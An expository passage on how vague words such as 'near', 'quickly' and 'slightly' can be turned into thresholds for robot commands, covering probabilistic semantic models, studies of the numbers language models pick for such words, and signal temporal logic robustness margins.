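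The same average curve fits three explanations of the spread, so survey averages alone can't show which is right. Different people may have different thresholds, or one person's threshold may shift from one occasion to the next. An epistemicist can also say that the threshold is a single exact number and that the spread measures our ignorance of it.

### How a listener could infer the threshold

The variable-threshold model takes the spread of thresholds as given. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a way for a listener to infer it. In their account, a speaker chooses a word because it is useful, so her choice is evidence about both the world and the threshold.

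The model has three layers. Let s be the fact in question (here a distance), u what the speaker says, and θ the threshold. In the notation of Franke's slides, slightly simplified:

1. A literal listener knows θ and believes whatever the word rules in: L₀(s | u, θ) = P(s | u is true at θ).
2. A speaker who knows s and θ prefers words that would lead this listener to the truth: S₁(u | s, θ) ∝ exp(α · (log L₀(s | u, θ) − C(u))).
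3. A pragmatic listener, who knows neither s nor θ, reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: L₁(s, θ | u) ∝ P(s) · P(θ) · S₁(u | s, θ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α is the speaker's rationality, which determines how strongly she prefers the better option. The speaker can also say nothing, which has zero cost and is never false. P(θ) is flat, so the listener starts by treating every threshold as equally likely.

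In a small example, a robot is 1, 2 or 3 metres from the charger, and the threshold is also 1, 2 or 3 metres. Each distance is equally likely, as is each threshold. The model applies no penalty for speaking and α is 1, so the speaker chooses each option in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the true distance.

Suppose the threshold is 2 metres and the robot is 1 metre away. If the speaker says "near", the literal listener gives 1 metre and 2 metres a probability of 1/2 each. If the speaker says nothing, the listener gives 1 metre a probability of 1/3. The speaker therefore says "near" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60. The same calculation gives the other cells of the table, with a zero wherever "near" would be false.

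| Distance | θ = 1 m | θ = 2 m | θ = 3 m | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 2 m | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 m | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 3.45 | |
| Share of total | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | | |

The last column shows how likely the listener thinks each distance is after hearing "near". She started with a third for each distance and now has 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The word made 3 metres less likely but didn't rule it out. The Open Encyclopedia describes the same difference between "tall", which shifts belief towards greater heights, and "taller than 173 cm", which rules out every height up to 173 cm.

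The bottom row shows her beliefs about the threshold, where the most lenient value is the most probable. With a threshold of 3 metres, "near" is true everywhere and so gives the listener no information, but a speaker still says it half the time if the word has no cost. Franke's slides use a rationality of 4 and a cost of 2. With those settings, the same case gives 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 for the three distances, and the strictest threshold gets 0.86. Raising the rationality to 4 without any cost changes little (0.56, 0.32 and 0.12).

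The precise numbers therefore depend heavily on parameters that nobody can look up. Xiang and colleagues note that no theory fully predicts what the cost should be, and that researchers usually estimate it from the data they want to explain.

This model of statements can be adapted to commands. For "wait near the charger", s becomes the distance the user wants, and the option of saying nothing becomes the shorter command "wait". Adding "near the charger" suggests that she cares about the distance. The adaptation assumes that she has a distance in mind, which may not be true, and that she had no other wording available. A realistic model would have to include alternatives such as "right next to the charger" and "within a metre".

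### Thresholds as conventions

In the model Qing and Franke present in *Meaning and Use of Gradable Adjectives*, speakers already know roughly where the threshold lies, because communities tend to settle on thresholds that make communication effective, whereas in Lassiter and Goodman's model the listener infers the threshold each time.

They measure how well a threshold communicates by the average probability that a listener ends up believing the true value. Adapted to "near", this expected success is

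ES(θ) = Σ P(s) · P(s), over distances s beyond θ, plus Σ P(s) · P(s | s ≤ θ), over distances s up to θ

The first sum covers the cases where the speaker can't truthfully say "near" and stays silent, so the listener keeps her prior belief. The second covers the cases where the speaker says "near", which narrows the range of distances the listener considers possible. Qing and Franke illustrate the trade-off with basketball players. If "tall" started at 2.2 metres, the word would be very informative but hardly ever apply. If it started at 1.8 metres, it would apply to most players and give little information about any of them.

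They then add a term for the word itself, so the utility of a threshold is U(θ) = ES(θ) + c · P(the word applies), where a negative c makes speakers more reluctant to use the word. A speaker adopts a threshold with probability proportional to exp(λ · U(θ)), where λ measures rationality. The probability that she uses the word for a given thing is the sum of the probabilities of all the thresholds that the thing meets.

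In the small case above, the expected success is 5/9 for a threshold of 1 metre, 4/9 for 2 metres and 3/9 for 3 metres, so the strictest threshold is best. With λ at 10 and c at 0, a speaker would call 1 metre near every time, 2 metres about 30 percent of the time and 3 metres about 8 percent of the time. Now suppose the comparison class changes so that the robot is usually further away, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three distances. The expected success becomes 0.55, 0.61 and 0.46, and the best threshold for "near" moves out to 2 metres.

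Qing and Franke tested this on 96 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw sets of 36 pictures and ticked every one they would describe with a given adjective. The adjectives were "big" (balls), "dark" (grey rectangles), "tall" (cartoon characters) and "full" (glasses of water). The team varied how the items in a set were distributed, with most at the low end of the scale in one version and most at the high end in another.

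The share of people who ticked an item rose along an S-shaped curve, as the variable-threshold model predicts. The curve also shifted with the set of items, so fewer people ticked the smaller items when there were many large ones. Qing and Franke had estimated their parameters from an earlier experiment by Solt and Gotzner with 194 participants, and the model's predictions accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the new data. They accounted for 90 percent when the easy cases, where the predicted probability of a yes was close to 0 or 1, were excluded.

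That is a strong result for such a small model, but the good fit for "full" is weaker evidence because the earlier experiment hadn't included that word, so the team had to estimate its value of c from the new data. The predictions for "tall" were also poor in two of the four kinds of set, possibly because the cartoon characters in the two experiments had different proportions.

The comparison class wasn't sufficient on its own either. The data ruled out a c of zero for every adjective, so each word has some strictness that doesn't come from the other items in view. The value of c was −0.024 for "tall", −0.064 for "big" and −0.158 for "full", which makes "full" the strictest, as expected of an absolute word.

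### What a word allows and what it suggests

Deciding whether a candle is tall is a different task from guessing the height of a candle that someone has called tall. Xiang and colleagues tested both tasks with sets of five pictures that ranged from the least to the greatest degree of some property. One group of 116 people ticked every picture that a sentence such as "It is tall" appropriately described. Another group of 135 read that a speaker had seen something tall and picked the picture that best matched their guess. A third group of 97 chose the most likely picture in each set without seeing any adjective, and the team used their answers as the prior beliefs in both models.

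People rarely accepted words like "full" and "straight" for any picture except the one showing the most of the property. They accepted words like "bent" and "open", which need only a small amount of the property, for nearly every picture except the one showing the least. For relative words such as "tall" and "wide", agreement rose more gradually as the property increased.

The team then compared the answers with both models' predictions. The table gives the correlation scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

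| Kind of word | Accepting a description: Lassiter and Goodman | Accepting a description: Qing and Franke | Guessing the degree: Lassiter and Goodman | Guessing the degree: Qing and Franke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ("tall") | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Maximum ("full") | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Minimum ("bent") | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Overall, both models predict what people guess better than what they accept. The failures are mostly with absolute words, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that for these words the models must be supplemented with conventions that tie the threshold to the end of the scale. "Near" is a relative word, so this weakness matters less for it.

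The difference between the two questions matters for a robot. In the small case, 3 metres counts as near under the threshold the listener finds most likely, but she gives only a 0.14 probability that the robot is there. A user who says "near" may agree, if asked, that 3 metres is near, and still be surprised to find the robot that far away.

Prior beliefs are a practical weakness of both models. When the team measured them a second way, by asking people to rate every picture with a slider, the ratings were almost flat and no longer distinguished the kinds of adjective. The team kept the first method because its results looked sensible. An engineer computing a threshold for "near" would also have to choose between the methods, and they could give different thresholds.

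### Time words depend on the event

People can say "I just had my birthday" a few days after the event, but not "I just brushed my teeth". *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the time span each adverbial covers depends on the event. The researchers fitted it to an earlier survey of native English speakers, which covered six events, from brushing teeth to marriage, and four adverbials: "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". For each event, 100 people rated how well each adverbial fitted at seven different intervals, which gave 16,800 ratings. The researchers converted these to a scale from 0 to 1.

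The model first converts the elapsed time t into a number between 0.5 and 1, using one parameter σ for each event:

x = Φ(t / σ)

It then scores the adverbial with a bell curve that has its own centre μ and width w:

score = exp(−½ · ((x − μ) / w)²)

For "recently" the fitted centre is 0.45 and the width 0.09. The fitted σ is 935 minutes for brushing teeth, 314,830 minutes (about 219 days) for a birthday and 2,334,869 minutes (about four and a half years) for a marriage. With those values, the formula gives these scores for "recently":

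| Time since the event | Brushing teeth | Birthday | Marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 day | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 1 month | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 year | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The formula uses t only in the ratio t/σ, so every event has the same curve for "recently", stretched or compressed in time. The score falls to one half after about two hours for brushing teeth, one month for a birthday and seven and a half months for a marriage. A programmer who wants one fixed limit for "recently" would have to choose among values that differ by a factor of up to about 2,500.

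The model needs 14 fitted numbers for the 24 combinations of event and adverbial, compared with 48 for a separate bell curve for each combination, and has the same average error on individual ratings, 0.20. But a new event still requires a new survey. Kenneweg and colleagues suspect that an event's duration and frequency determine its σ, which would make the survey unnecessary, but they haven't yet shown how.

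The formula also gives some odd scores. For example, it scores "some time ago" at 0.34 for something that happened just now, and its average error is largest for that adverbial, at 0.28.

These adverbials refer to the past, while "quickly" limits future time. The meaning of "quickly" probably depends on the event too, since a quick trip across a room takes seconds and a quick clean of the whole house takes much longer. If so, a robot should store the T of the charger formula as a multiple of how long the errand normally takes. The survey offers no evidence about what that multiple should be.

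### "Near" and "a few"

None of these experiments used "near" or "a few". The most similar words to "near" that they used were adjectives of length and height, which shifted with the comparison class, as degree semantics predicts. Kenneweg and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to spatial words. If it does, and people were evenly divided over whether 1.4 metres counts as near in a room 8 metres across, they would be evenly divided over 7 metres in a hall 40 metres across. This is a guess that an experiment could easily refute. People may instead judge "near" by what the robot has to do there, and if it has to stay within a cable's length, the size of the hall wouldn't matter.

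"A few" has two thresholds, so its curve should rise and then fall. Suppose the lower limit is equally likely to be two or three, and the upper limit, independently, four, five or six. Then two cups would count as a few with probability 0.50, three or four cups with certainty, five with probability 0.67 and six with 0.33. (These limits are invented to show the shape of the curve.)

The alternatives are also different for counts. A person who wants exactly three cups can say "three", which is as short as "a few", so saying "a few" suggests that the exact number doesn't matter to her or that she doesn't know it. A model that compares "a few" only with silence can't account for this inference. The Open Encyclopedia notes that one function of vague words is to let speakers stay truthful when they are uncertain.

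### How much people disagree

The variable-threshold model predicts that people will disagree most about cases near the midpoint of the curve. For "tall", two people with independent thresholds would disagree about a man of 180 centimetres half the time, a man of 185 about 27 percent of the time, and a man of 190 about 4 percent of the time.

The survey of time adverbials gives a rough measure of how much people actually disagree. The fitted curves differed from the ratings by 0.20 on average, a fifth of the whole scale. Giving each combination its own curve didn't reduce this error, so much of it presumably comes from disagreement among the raters, although both versions use bell curves and could share the same faults. People seem to agree more about "just", with an average error of 0.16, than about "some time ago".

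Some of the disagreement is systematic. According to the Open Encyclopedia, a person's own height influences whom they call tall, and a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old draw the line for "old" in different places. The encyclopedia calls such disagreement permissible, meaning that neither person is necessarily wrong. Two members of a household could want a robot at different distances when they say "near", and the average distance might suit neither of them.

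People are also inconsistent with themselves. The Open Encyclopedia cites 1978 work by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which people disagreed with one another about borderline cases, such as whether an elevator is a vehicle, and were also inconsistent in their own answers. Qing and Franke's experiment couldn't detect this because each participant judged each adjective only once. Measuring it requires asking the same person the same question again later. A user who accepts 1.4 metres as near on Monday and rejects it on Thursday may still want the same thing, but no single threshold will match both answers.

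## What numbers do language models choose for vague words?

In many systems, no person sets a threshold for a vague word. The language model that translates the command fills in a number because the output has a field for one. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) presents BRIDGE, a system through which people adjust the movements of a robot that scratches, feeds or bathes them. For "Move faster near my wrist", the model writes a change magnitude, where 1 means no change. The change fades out exponentially instead of stopping at a fixed boundary. The model is prompted to give the shortest possible output so that the robot reacts sooner, which leaves no room to explain where the magnitude came from.

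### Ten words, five numbers

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) measured the numbers that one model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, chose for ten words of degree. In the paper's invented workplace, a role divides its time among three tasks, in shares that add up to 100 percent. The model could change the shares only by calling a software tool that accepts numbers, so it had to turn an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" into a number.

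Tabach put each of the ten words into this sentence and ran each version 30 times, each in a fresh session. In a larger set of runs, the prompt also included the current share. He then repeated everything at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random, for a total of 6,620 runs. When control prompts gave an exact share, the model produced exactly that share, so any distortion arises when the model turns a word into a number.

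At temperature zero, the ten words produced five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 0.50 in every run. "Moderately" gave the lowest median, 0.45. The stronger words gave 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70, with "drastically" and "dramatically" at 0.70. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.845, where 1 would mean that stronger words always gave higher shares.

The model's five numbers for ten words were close to the six that Tabach's scale required. Tabach had sorted the words into only six levels of strength, with "slightly" and "marginally" on the same level. The model departed from the scale by giving the two weakest levels the same number and "moderately" too low a number, and its numbers for the stronger words did not consistently follow the scale's order. Tabach suggests that "moderately" may have worked as advice to keep things moderate.

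The 0.50 is also hard to interpret. Tabach thinks it may be a hedge, the least committal figure available. But these prompts didn't state the current share, and "slightly more" means a small increase from that share. The command was therefore underspecified as well as vague, and defining "slightly" more precisely could not have settled the answer. Tabach also didn't test a version without a word of degree. If "Architects should spend more time on innovation" also gives 0.50, the model gives that figure for any request for more, and the weak words had no effect.

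### When the model knows the starting value

In the larger set of runs, the prompt gave the current share, which ranged over ten values from 0 to 89 percent, and asked the model to "slightly increase innovation", or to increase it "drastically", and so on. Grouping the answers by starting share explained 0.782 of the variation in their rank order, while grouping them by word explained 0.079. (The figures come from separate tests, so they aren't two shares of one total.)

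Tabach concludes that the starting state outweighs the choice of word. But if the numbers describe the final share, the study's main measure, they don't by themselves show that anything went wrong. An assistant that added 2 points for the weakest word, 4 for the next and so on up to 20 for the strongest, whatever the starting share, would keep every distinction the user makes. Yet over the nine starting shares up to 75 percent, the start would account for about 94 percent of the ordinary variance in its final shares and the word for about 6 percent, because the starting shares differ much more than the amounts added.

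The gap between weak and strong words at each starting share is better evidence. When the starting share was 0 or 5 percent, the median for the stronger words was about 40 points higher than for the weaker ones. For starting shares up to 10 percent, the order of the words was nearly as intended (rank correlation above 0.91). The gap shrank to 5 points at a starting share of 50 percent and disappeared at 75 percent, where all ten words gave 80 percent.

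Smaller steps are sensible when there is less room to move. An assistant could move a tenth of the remaining range for "slightly" and three quarters of it for "drastically". That gives 10 and 75 percent when starting from 0, and 77.5 and about 94 percent when starting from 75. The step sizes depend heavily on the starting value, but the stronger word still produces a larger change. Starting from 75 percent, Claude Haiku added 5 of the 25 available points for every word, so the user's choice of word made no difference.

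At 89 percent the model behaved differently. The words up to "moderately" produced small increases in all 30 runs. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no tool call in any run, and "dramatically" produced none in 29 of 30. The model usually replied in text that the shares had to add up to 100. Replacing "dramatically" with "drastically" led the model to act in 28 runs and produced the largest change, with a median of 91.2 percent, which Tabach describes as near the local ceiling. Perhaps "drastically" works like "as much as possible", which a system can always satisfy.

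These patterns held when the temperature went from 0 to 0.7, but the answers became less repeatable. The share of word-and-start combinations with more than one answer rose from 24 to 69 percent.

Tabach tested one model on one artificial task, using only requests to increase something, and had no human participants. He plans to give people the same ten words. If they also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same amount, the model is following English usage rather than making an error.

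### Other models and other scales

Studies of other models suggest that models usually put vague words in roughly the same order as people do, but often give them different values. Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, tested 11 models and 120 people on modifiers, the words in these studies that are closest to Tabach's. In a typical question, a 120-centimetre plant is tall, an 80-centimetre plant is short, and the model or person must decide which heights between 60 and 140 centimetres count as "very tall" or "slightly tall".

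With "very" and "extremely", both people and models became stricter. With weakening words such as "relatively", people's agreement peaked at around 110 centimetres and then fell, while the models' agreement kept rising with height, so they were most likely to count the tallest plants as slightly tall. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because people had to give a range of heights, including an upper limit. The models were given one height at a time, and a very tall plant is arguably at least slightly tall. The models are about two years old, and those with better general benchmark scores came closer to people.

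*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the percentages that 19 newer models assigned to 11 probability expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher percentages than people for the words in between. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 percent for models and 37 for people. The human average combines two common readings, since some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about an even chance. A model that answers 51 percent uses the second reading without warning users who hold the first.

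*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), an earlier study of words such as "maybe" and "probably not", was less favourable. One of the team wrote in Fortune (2026) that models often fail to align with humans when they communicate uncertainty. The uncertainty words that models produce also need careful interpretation. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the numbers people assign to 115 expressions to estimate how confident models were in their answers. The resulting scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems.

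Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converts between numbers and words consistently. The model chose a word for a given number, then converted that word back into a number in a separate query. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, the average error of a program that always answers 50. Tabach used Claude Haiku 4.5, so a larger model might well distinguish more of his ten words.

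Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 objects and asked them to describe the number of black squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", or the equivalents in five other languages. Both groups also estimated the percentage of black squares, so that the team could distinguish differences in word use from miscounts. The two models that reason at length before answering mostly ranked the words in the same order as people did. But people most typically used "most" for 91 to 100 percent, while the models most typically used it for somewhere between 51 and 70 percent. It is hard to infer from pictures of 100 objects how many cups are "a few", though *VAQUUM*, by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, confirms that object counts influence both models' and people's use of such words.

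The evidence on distance is weaker because it includes no comparison with human answers. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) asked eight small open models about pairs of named places and estimated the distance at which each model's answers switch from "close" to "far". The table gives these distances in kilometres, leaving out the two smallest models, whose yes-or-no answers were no better than guessing.

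| Model | UK, yes or no | UK, choice of three places | US, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 43.2 | 1,824 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.9 | 44.0 | 1,226 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 20.8 | 56.4 | 1,035 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 19.7 | 28.1 | 345 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 43.7 | 1,055 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 | 44.9 | 1,583 |

A change of comparison class should produce the jump from the UK to the US, although the size of the jump varies greatly between models. The difference between the two question formats is harder to justify. Radouane and colleagues think that the three places offered create their own scale, which pulls the cut-off towards the middle of the data. A programmer who rewords the prompt in a command system could unintentionally shift the limit for "close" in the same way. The questions also named places without giving distances, so the figures may reflect mistaken distances as well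 as how a model interprets "close". Supplying the measured distances, and even a definition of the threshold, didn't improve these small models' answers.

Speed words may not affect a robot's movements at all. *TempoBridge* (2026) describes tests on a real robot arm with two-part commands, one part to be done "quickly" and the other "slowly". The baseline was π0.5, a policy that converts camera images and instructions directly into movements. Adding a component that scales the movements according to the words made the arm's speed differ more, and more consistently, between "quickly" and "slowly". With that component, the median speed was higher for "quickly" in all three tasks, but this doesn't show whether a person would call either speed quick.

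### Why the number is hard to notice

Suppose a user says, "Be near the charger within 30 seconds and stay there for a minute", and a model returns:

F[0,30] G[0,60] (1 − distance to c ≥ 0)

The user supplied the 30 and the 60, and the model supplied the 1, but the formula doesn't show this because STL has no notation for where a number came from. If the user compares the formula with her command, she finds both her numbers in the right places and a distance that seems reasonable for "near". She would have found 0.8 or 1.5 metres just as reasonable, since she had no exact distance in mind. She will therefore notice a limit of 20 metres, but not one that sounds plausible but is wrong for this errand, such as one metre when the charging cable is 60 centimetres long.

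Later checks against the formula don't help either, because a robot that stops 95 centimetres from the charger passes them all and never charges. Claude Haiku's inaction at 89 percent was at least visible, but when a model picks a number without saying so, the log shows every step as a success.

It is harder for a user to notice that two vague words were given the same number than to notice a wrong value. If she asks for "slightly more" and gets 0.50, the number may look fine, and she has no reason to issue a second command and discover that "somewhat more" also gives 0.50. Translating the formula back into English for her approval helps only if the translation keeps the number. For example, she can object to the 1-metre limit if she reads "stay within 1 metre of the charger", but not if the translation repeats her own phrase, "stay near the charger".

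A system could label each number with its source, such as "from the command" for the 30 and the 60 and "assumed" for the 1, so that the user knows which one to check. Developers can also test the translator by changing a single word, as Tabach did, and including the version he left out. If "go to the charger", "go quickly to the charger" and "go very quickly to the charger" all produce a deadline of 30 seconds, the 30 doesn't come from "quickly".

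## What does a robustness margin tell us about a vague command?

STL adds a signed score, called robustness, to its verdicts. If a translator fills in 1 metre for "near", robustness measures how far a behaviour is from that limit, and therefore how much the threshold could move before the verdict changed.

### Computing the margin

Robustness began as a way to deal with noise. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals under the requirement that a value which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals meet it, but one only barely, and a little added noise makes it fail. A yes-or-no verdict is the same for both signals. Fainekos and Pappas therefore defined a numerical score for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and in 2010 Donzé and Maler defined scores for both space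 and time.

Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, state the rules recursively, so that the score of a formula comes from the scores of its parts. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

- **Predicate** h ≥ 0: the value of h at time t. For "within d of the charger", this is d − distance.
- **Not** φ: −ρ(φ, t).
- φ **and** ψ: the smaller of the two scores.
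- φ **or** ψ: the larger of the two scores.
- **Always**, G[a,b] φ: the smallest score of φ between t + a and t + b.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] φ: the largest score of φ between t + a and t + b.
- φ **until** ψ: for each moment in the window, take the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score up to then. The result is the largest of these values.

A positive score means the behaviour satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it doesn't. A score of zero can mean either. For example, a robot exactly 1 metre from the charger has a margin of zero both for "within 1 metre", which is true, and for "not within 1 metre", which is false.

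The robustness margin of the charger formula F[0,T] G[0,w] (d − distance to c ≥ 0) is the largest of the minimum margins found in each possible wait. In the earlier drive, recorded once a second, the nine margins with d at 1 metre are −3.0, −2.0, −1.0, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. With a wait of 3 seconds, the six starts from second 0 to second 5 have minimums of −3.0, −2.0, −1.0, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. The largest is 0.1, so the drive satisfies the formula with a margin of 10 centimetres.

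The smallest limit under which this drive passes is 0.9 metres (1.0 − 0.1). In a formula with one distance threshold d, the margin is always d minus that smallest limit.

A longer errand has d = 1.0 metre, T = 30 seconds and w = 10 seconds. If the robot's greatest distance from the charger in the best 10-second stretch is 0.7 metres, the robustness is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 metres. The drive would still pass with any limit of 0.7 metres or more, so a user whose own limit for "near" is in that range has no reason to complain about the distance. If no admissible sharpening of "near" is stricter than 0.7 metres, the wait is also near in the supervaluationist's sense.

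For "don't park near the charger", the margin protects against larger limits instead. If d is 1 metre and the robot never comes closer than 1.8 metres, its margin is 0.8 metres, and it obeys the command for every limit below 1.8 metres.

### From sensor errors to sharpenings

Donzé and colleagues give a guarantee about noise. If a recording satisfies a formula with margin ρ, every other recording that differs from it by less than ρ at every moment also satisfies the formula. This carries over to vague words because, in a predicate such as d − distance, a sensor that reads 10 centimetres too high and a limit d that is 10 centimetres stricter both lower the value by 0.1.

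A formula can have many thresholds, which may move in different directions, so the general claim needs a proof. **If thresholds enter a formula additively and its time windows stay fixed, shifting each threshold by at most δ changes the robustness by at most δ.** "Additively" means that the predicate adds or subtracts the threshold, as d − distance does. The proof works outwards from the predicates:

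1. The value of each predicate changes by at most δ, because the threshold does.
2. "Not" reverses the sign of both the old score and the new one, so the gap between them keeps its size.
3. "And" and "always" take the smallest of several scores. Call the old scores a₁, a₂, … and the new ones b₁, b₂, …, with each b within δ of its a. No b can be lower than min(a) − δ. At the position where a is smallest, b is at most min(a) + δ. So min(b) lies within δ of min(a).
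4. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest score, and the same argument applies with the inequalities reversed.
5. "Until" only combines minimums and maximums, so it can't widen the gap either.

Because the windows are fixed, the old and new formulas cover the same moments. (In continuous time, greatest lower bounds and least upper bounds replace the smallest and largest scores, with the same result.) If the original margin is greater than δ, the new one is greater than zero, so the behaviour satisfies the new formula. This holds for every sharpening that keeps each threshold within δ of its chosen value.

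The computed score can understate how much noise the robot can tolerate. In an example adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, two chargers stand 1 metre apart along a wall, and the robot must stay within 1.5 metres of at least one of them. It waits halfway between them, 0.5 metres from each, so its robustness is 1.0 metre. Yet it could roll 2 metres along the wall in either direction before it was too far from both. The score is exactly right, however, as a measure of how much stricter "near" can become, since the robot fails as soon as the limit drops below 0.5 metres. In any formula without "not", making every predicate stricter by the same amount lowers the score by exactly that amount.

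The guarantee treats each occurrence of a word separately. "The robot is near the charger or it isn't" is true under every sharpening, but its margin at the threshold is zero. The proof allows the first "near" and the implicit second "near" to mean different distances, while any sensible sharpening would use the same distance for both.

The time windows have to stay fixed because a small change in a deadline can change the robustness a lot. In the once-a-second recording, the robustness is 0.1 metres with a deadline of 4 seconds, −0.2 with 3 seconds and −1.0 with 2 seconds. The size of each drop depends on how fast the robot was moving at the time, so a margin in metres cannot show how much the deadline for "quickly" can be tightened.

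### The margin depends on a number someone else chose

If a drive's critical limit is 0.7 metres, its margin is 0.1 metres when d is 0.8 metres and 1.3 metres when d is 2 metres. The larger margin doesn't make 2 metres a better reading of "near". With a 1-metre limit, a robot that waits at 0.7 metres has a margin of 0.3 metres but still can't charge, because the 60-centimetre charging cable is too short. The margin covers errors in d up to its own size, so anyone relying on it has to know how large the error might be.

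The margin also doesn't measure how near people would say the robot is. Suppose, for illustration, that people's thresholds for "near" follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. At 0.7 metres the margin is 0.3 metres, and about 93 percent of people would call the robot near. At 0.5 metres the margin is two thirds larger, but the percentage only rises to 99. The margins at 5 and 8 metres are very different, although almost nobody would call the robot near at either distance.

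With d set at the mean, one can convert the margin into the share of thresholds that the behaviour meets:

share = Φ(ρ / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the thresholds and Φ is the same S-shaped function as before. With σ at 0.5 metres instead of 0.2, a margin of 0.3 metres would meet only 73 percent of thresholds. The value of σ has to come from people's judgements, because the robustness calculation doesn't supply it.

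### Metres, degrees and seconds

The margin for an "and" command is the smallest of the margins for its parts, even when those parts have different units. Suppose a robot must wait within 1 metre of its charger and keep its battery below 40 degrees Celsius. Robot A has margins of 0.3 metres and 5 degrees, and robot B has 0.5 metres and 0.4 degrees. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.4, so B looks better. If a programmer switches from metres to centimetres, A scores 5 and B still scores 0.4, so A looks better. Both robots satisfy the command in either case, but their ranking depends on the choice of units.

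In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) scale every signal to between −1 and 1 so that scores on different scales become comparable. For vague words, dividing each predicate by the uncertainty in its threshold is more useful. If the limit for "near" could be off by 0.4 metres and the speed that counts as "quick" by 0.1 metres per second, the distance margin is divided by 0.4 and the speed margin by 0.1. By the theorem, with δ equal to 1, a scaled margin above 1 guarantees satisfaction under every combination of limits within those tolerances.

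### Slack in the deadline

Two robots can each wait at 0.7 metres and score 0.3, even though one starts its wait at second 5 and the other at second 30, the last moment the formula allows. The score does not measure this difference, so a command that includes "quickly" should be judged by its margin in time.

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure slack in time, meaning how far a behaviour can shift earlier or later without changing the verdict. Their synchronous version shifts the verdict on the whole formula, while the asynchronous version lets each predicate shift separately and never gives more slack. The difference matters when several things must coincide. If a second robot has to hold a door open during the wait, delaying both robots by ten seconds may do no harm, but delaying only one makes the errand fail. Rodionova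 and colleagues also compute control inputs that maximise the slack, which is faster with the synchronous version.

Suppose a robot comes within 1.0 metre of the charger at second 18, moves in by 0.1 metres a second until it reaches 0.7 metres at second 21, and stays there for a long time. Under the 30-second deadline, it has a spatial margin of 0.3 metres and could be 12 seconds late. It might seem to satisfy any pair of sharpenings within those two margins, including a limit of 0.7 metres with a deadline of 18 seconds. But at second 18 it is still 1.0 metre away. These are the strictest combinations it meets, in whole seconds:

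| Limit for "near" | Earliest deadline met | Distance given up | Seconds given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 18 s | 0.0 m | 12 s |
| 0.9 m | 19 s | 0.1 m | 11 s |
| 0.8 m | 20 s | 0.2 m | 10 s |
| 0.7 m | 21 s | 0.3 m | 9 s |

In *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, Schön and Lindemann (2026) define robustness as a list of this kind. It is a Pareto set, meaning that no entry can gain in space without losing in time, or the reverse. They show why the pair of separate margins is too optimistic, and they argue that treating time as one more spatial dimension doesn't help. Shifting a slowly changing signal by a second barely alters its values, while the same shift can change a fast signal completely, so there is no fixed conversion between seconds and metres. Because the full set is difficult to compute, they also offer a score that is easier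 to compute and may understate the slack but never overstates it. For "go quickly and wait near the charger", the set can be read directly as the combinations of "quickly" and "near" that a drive satisfies.

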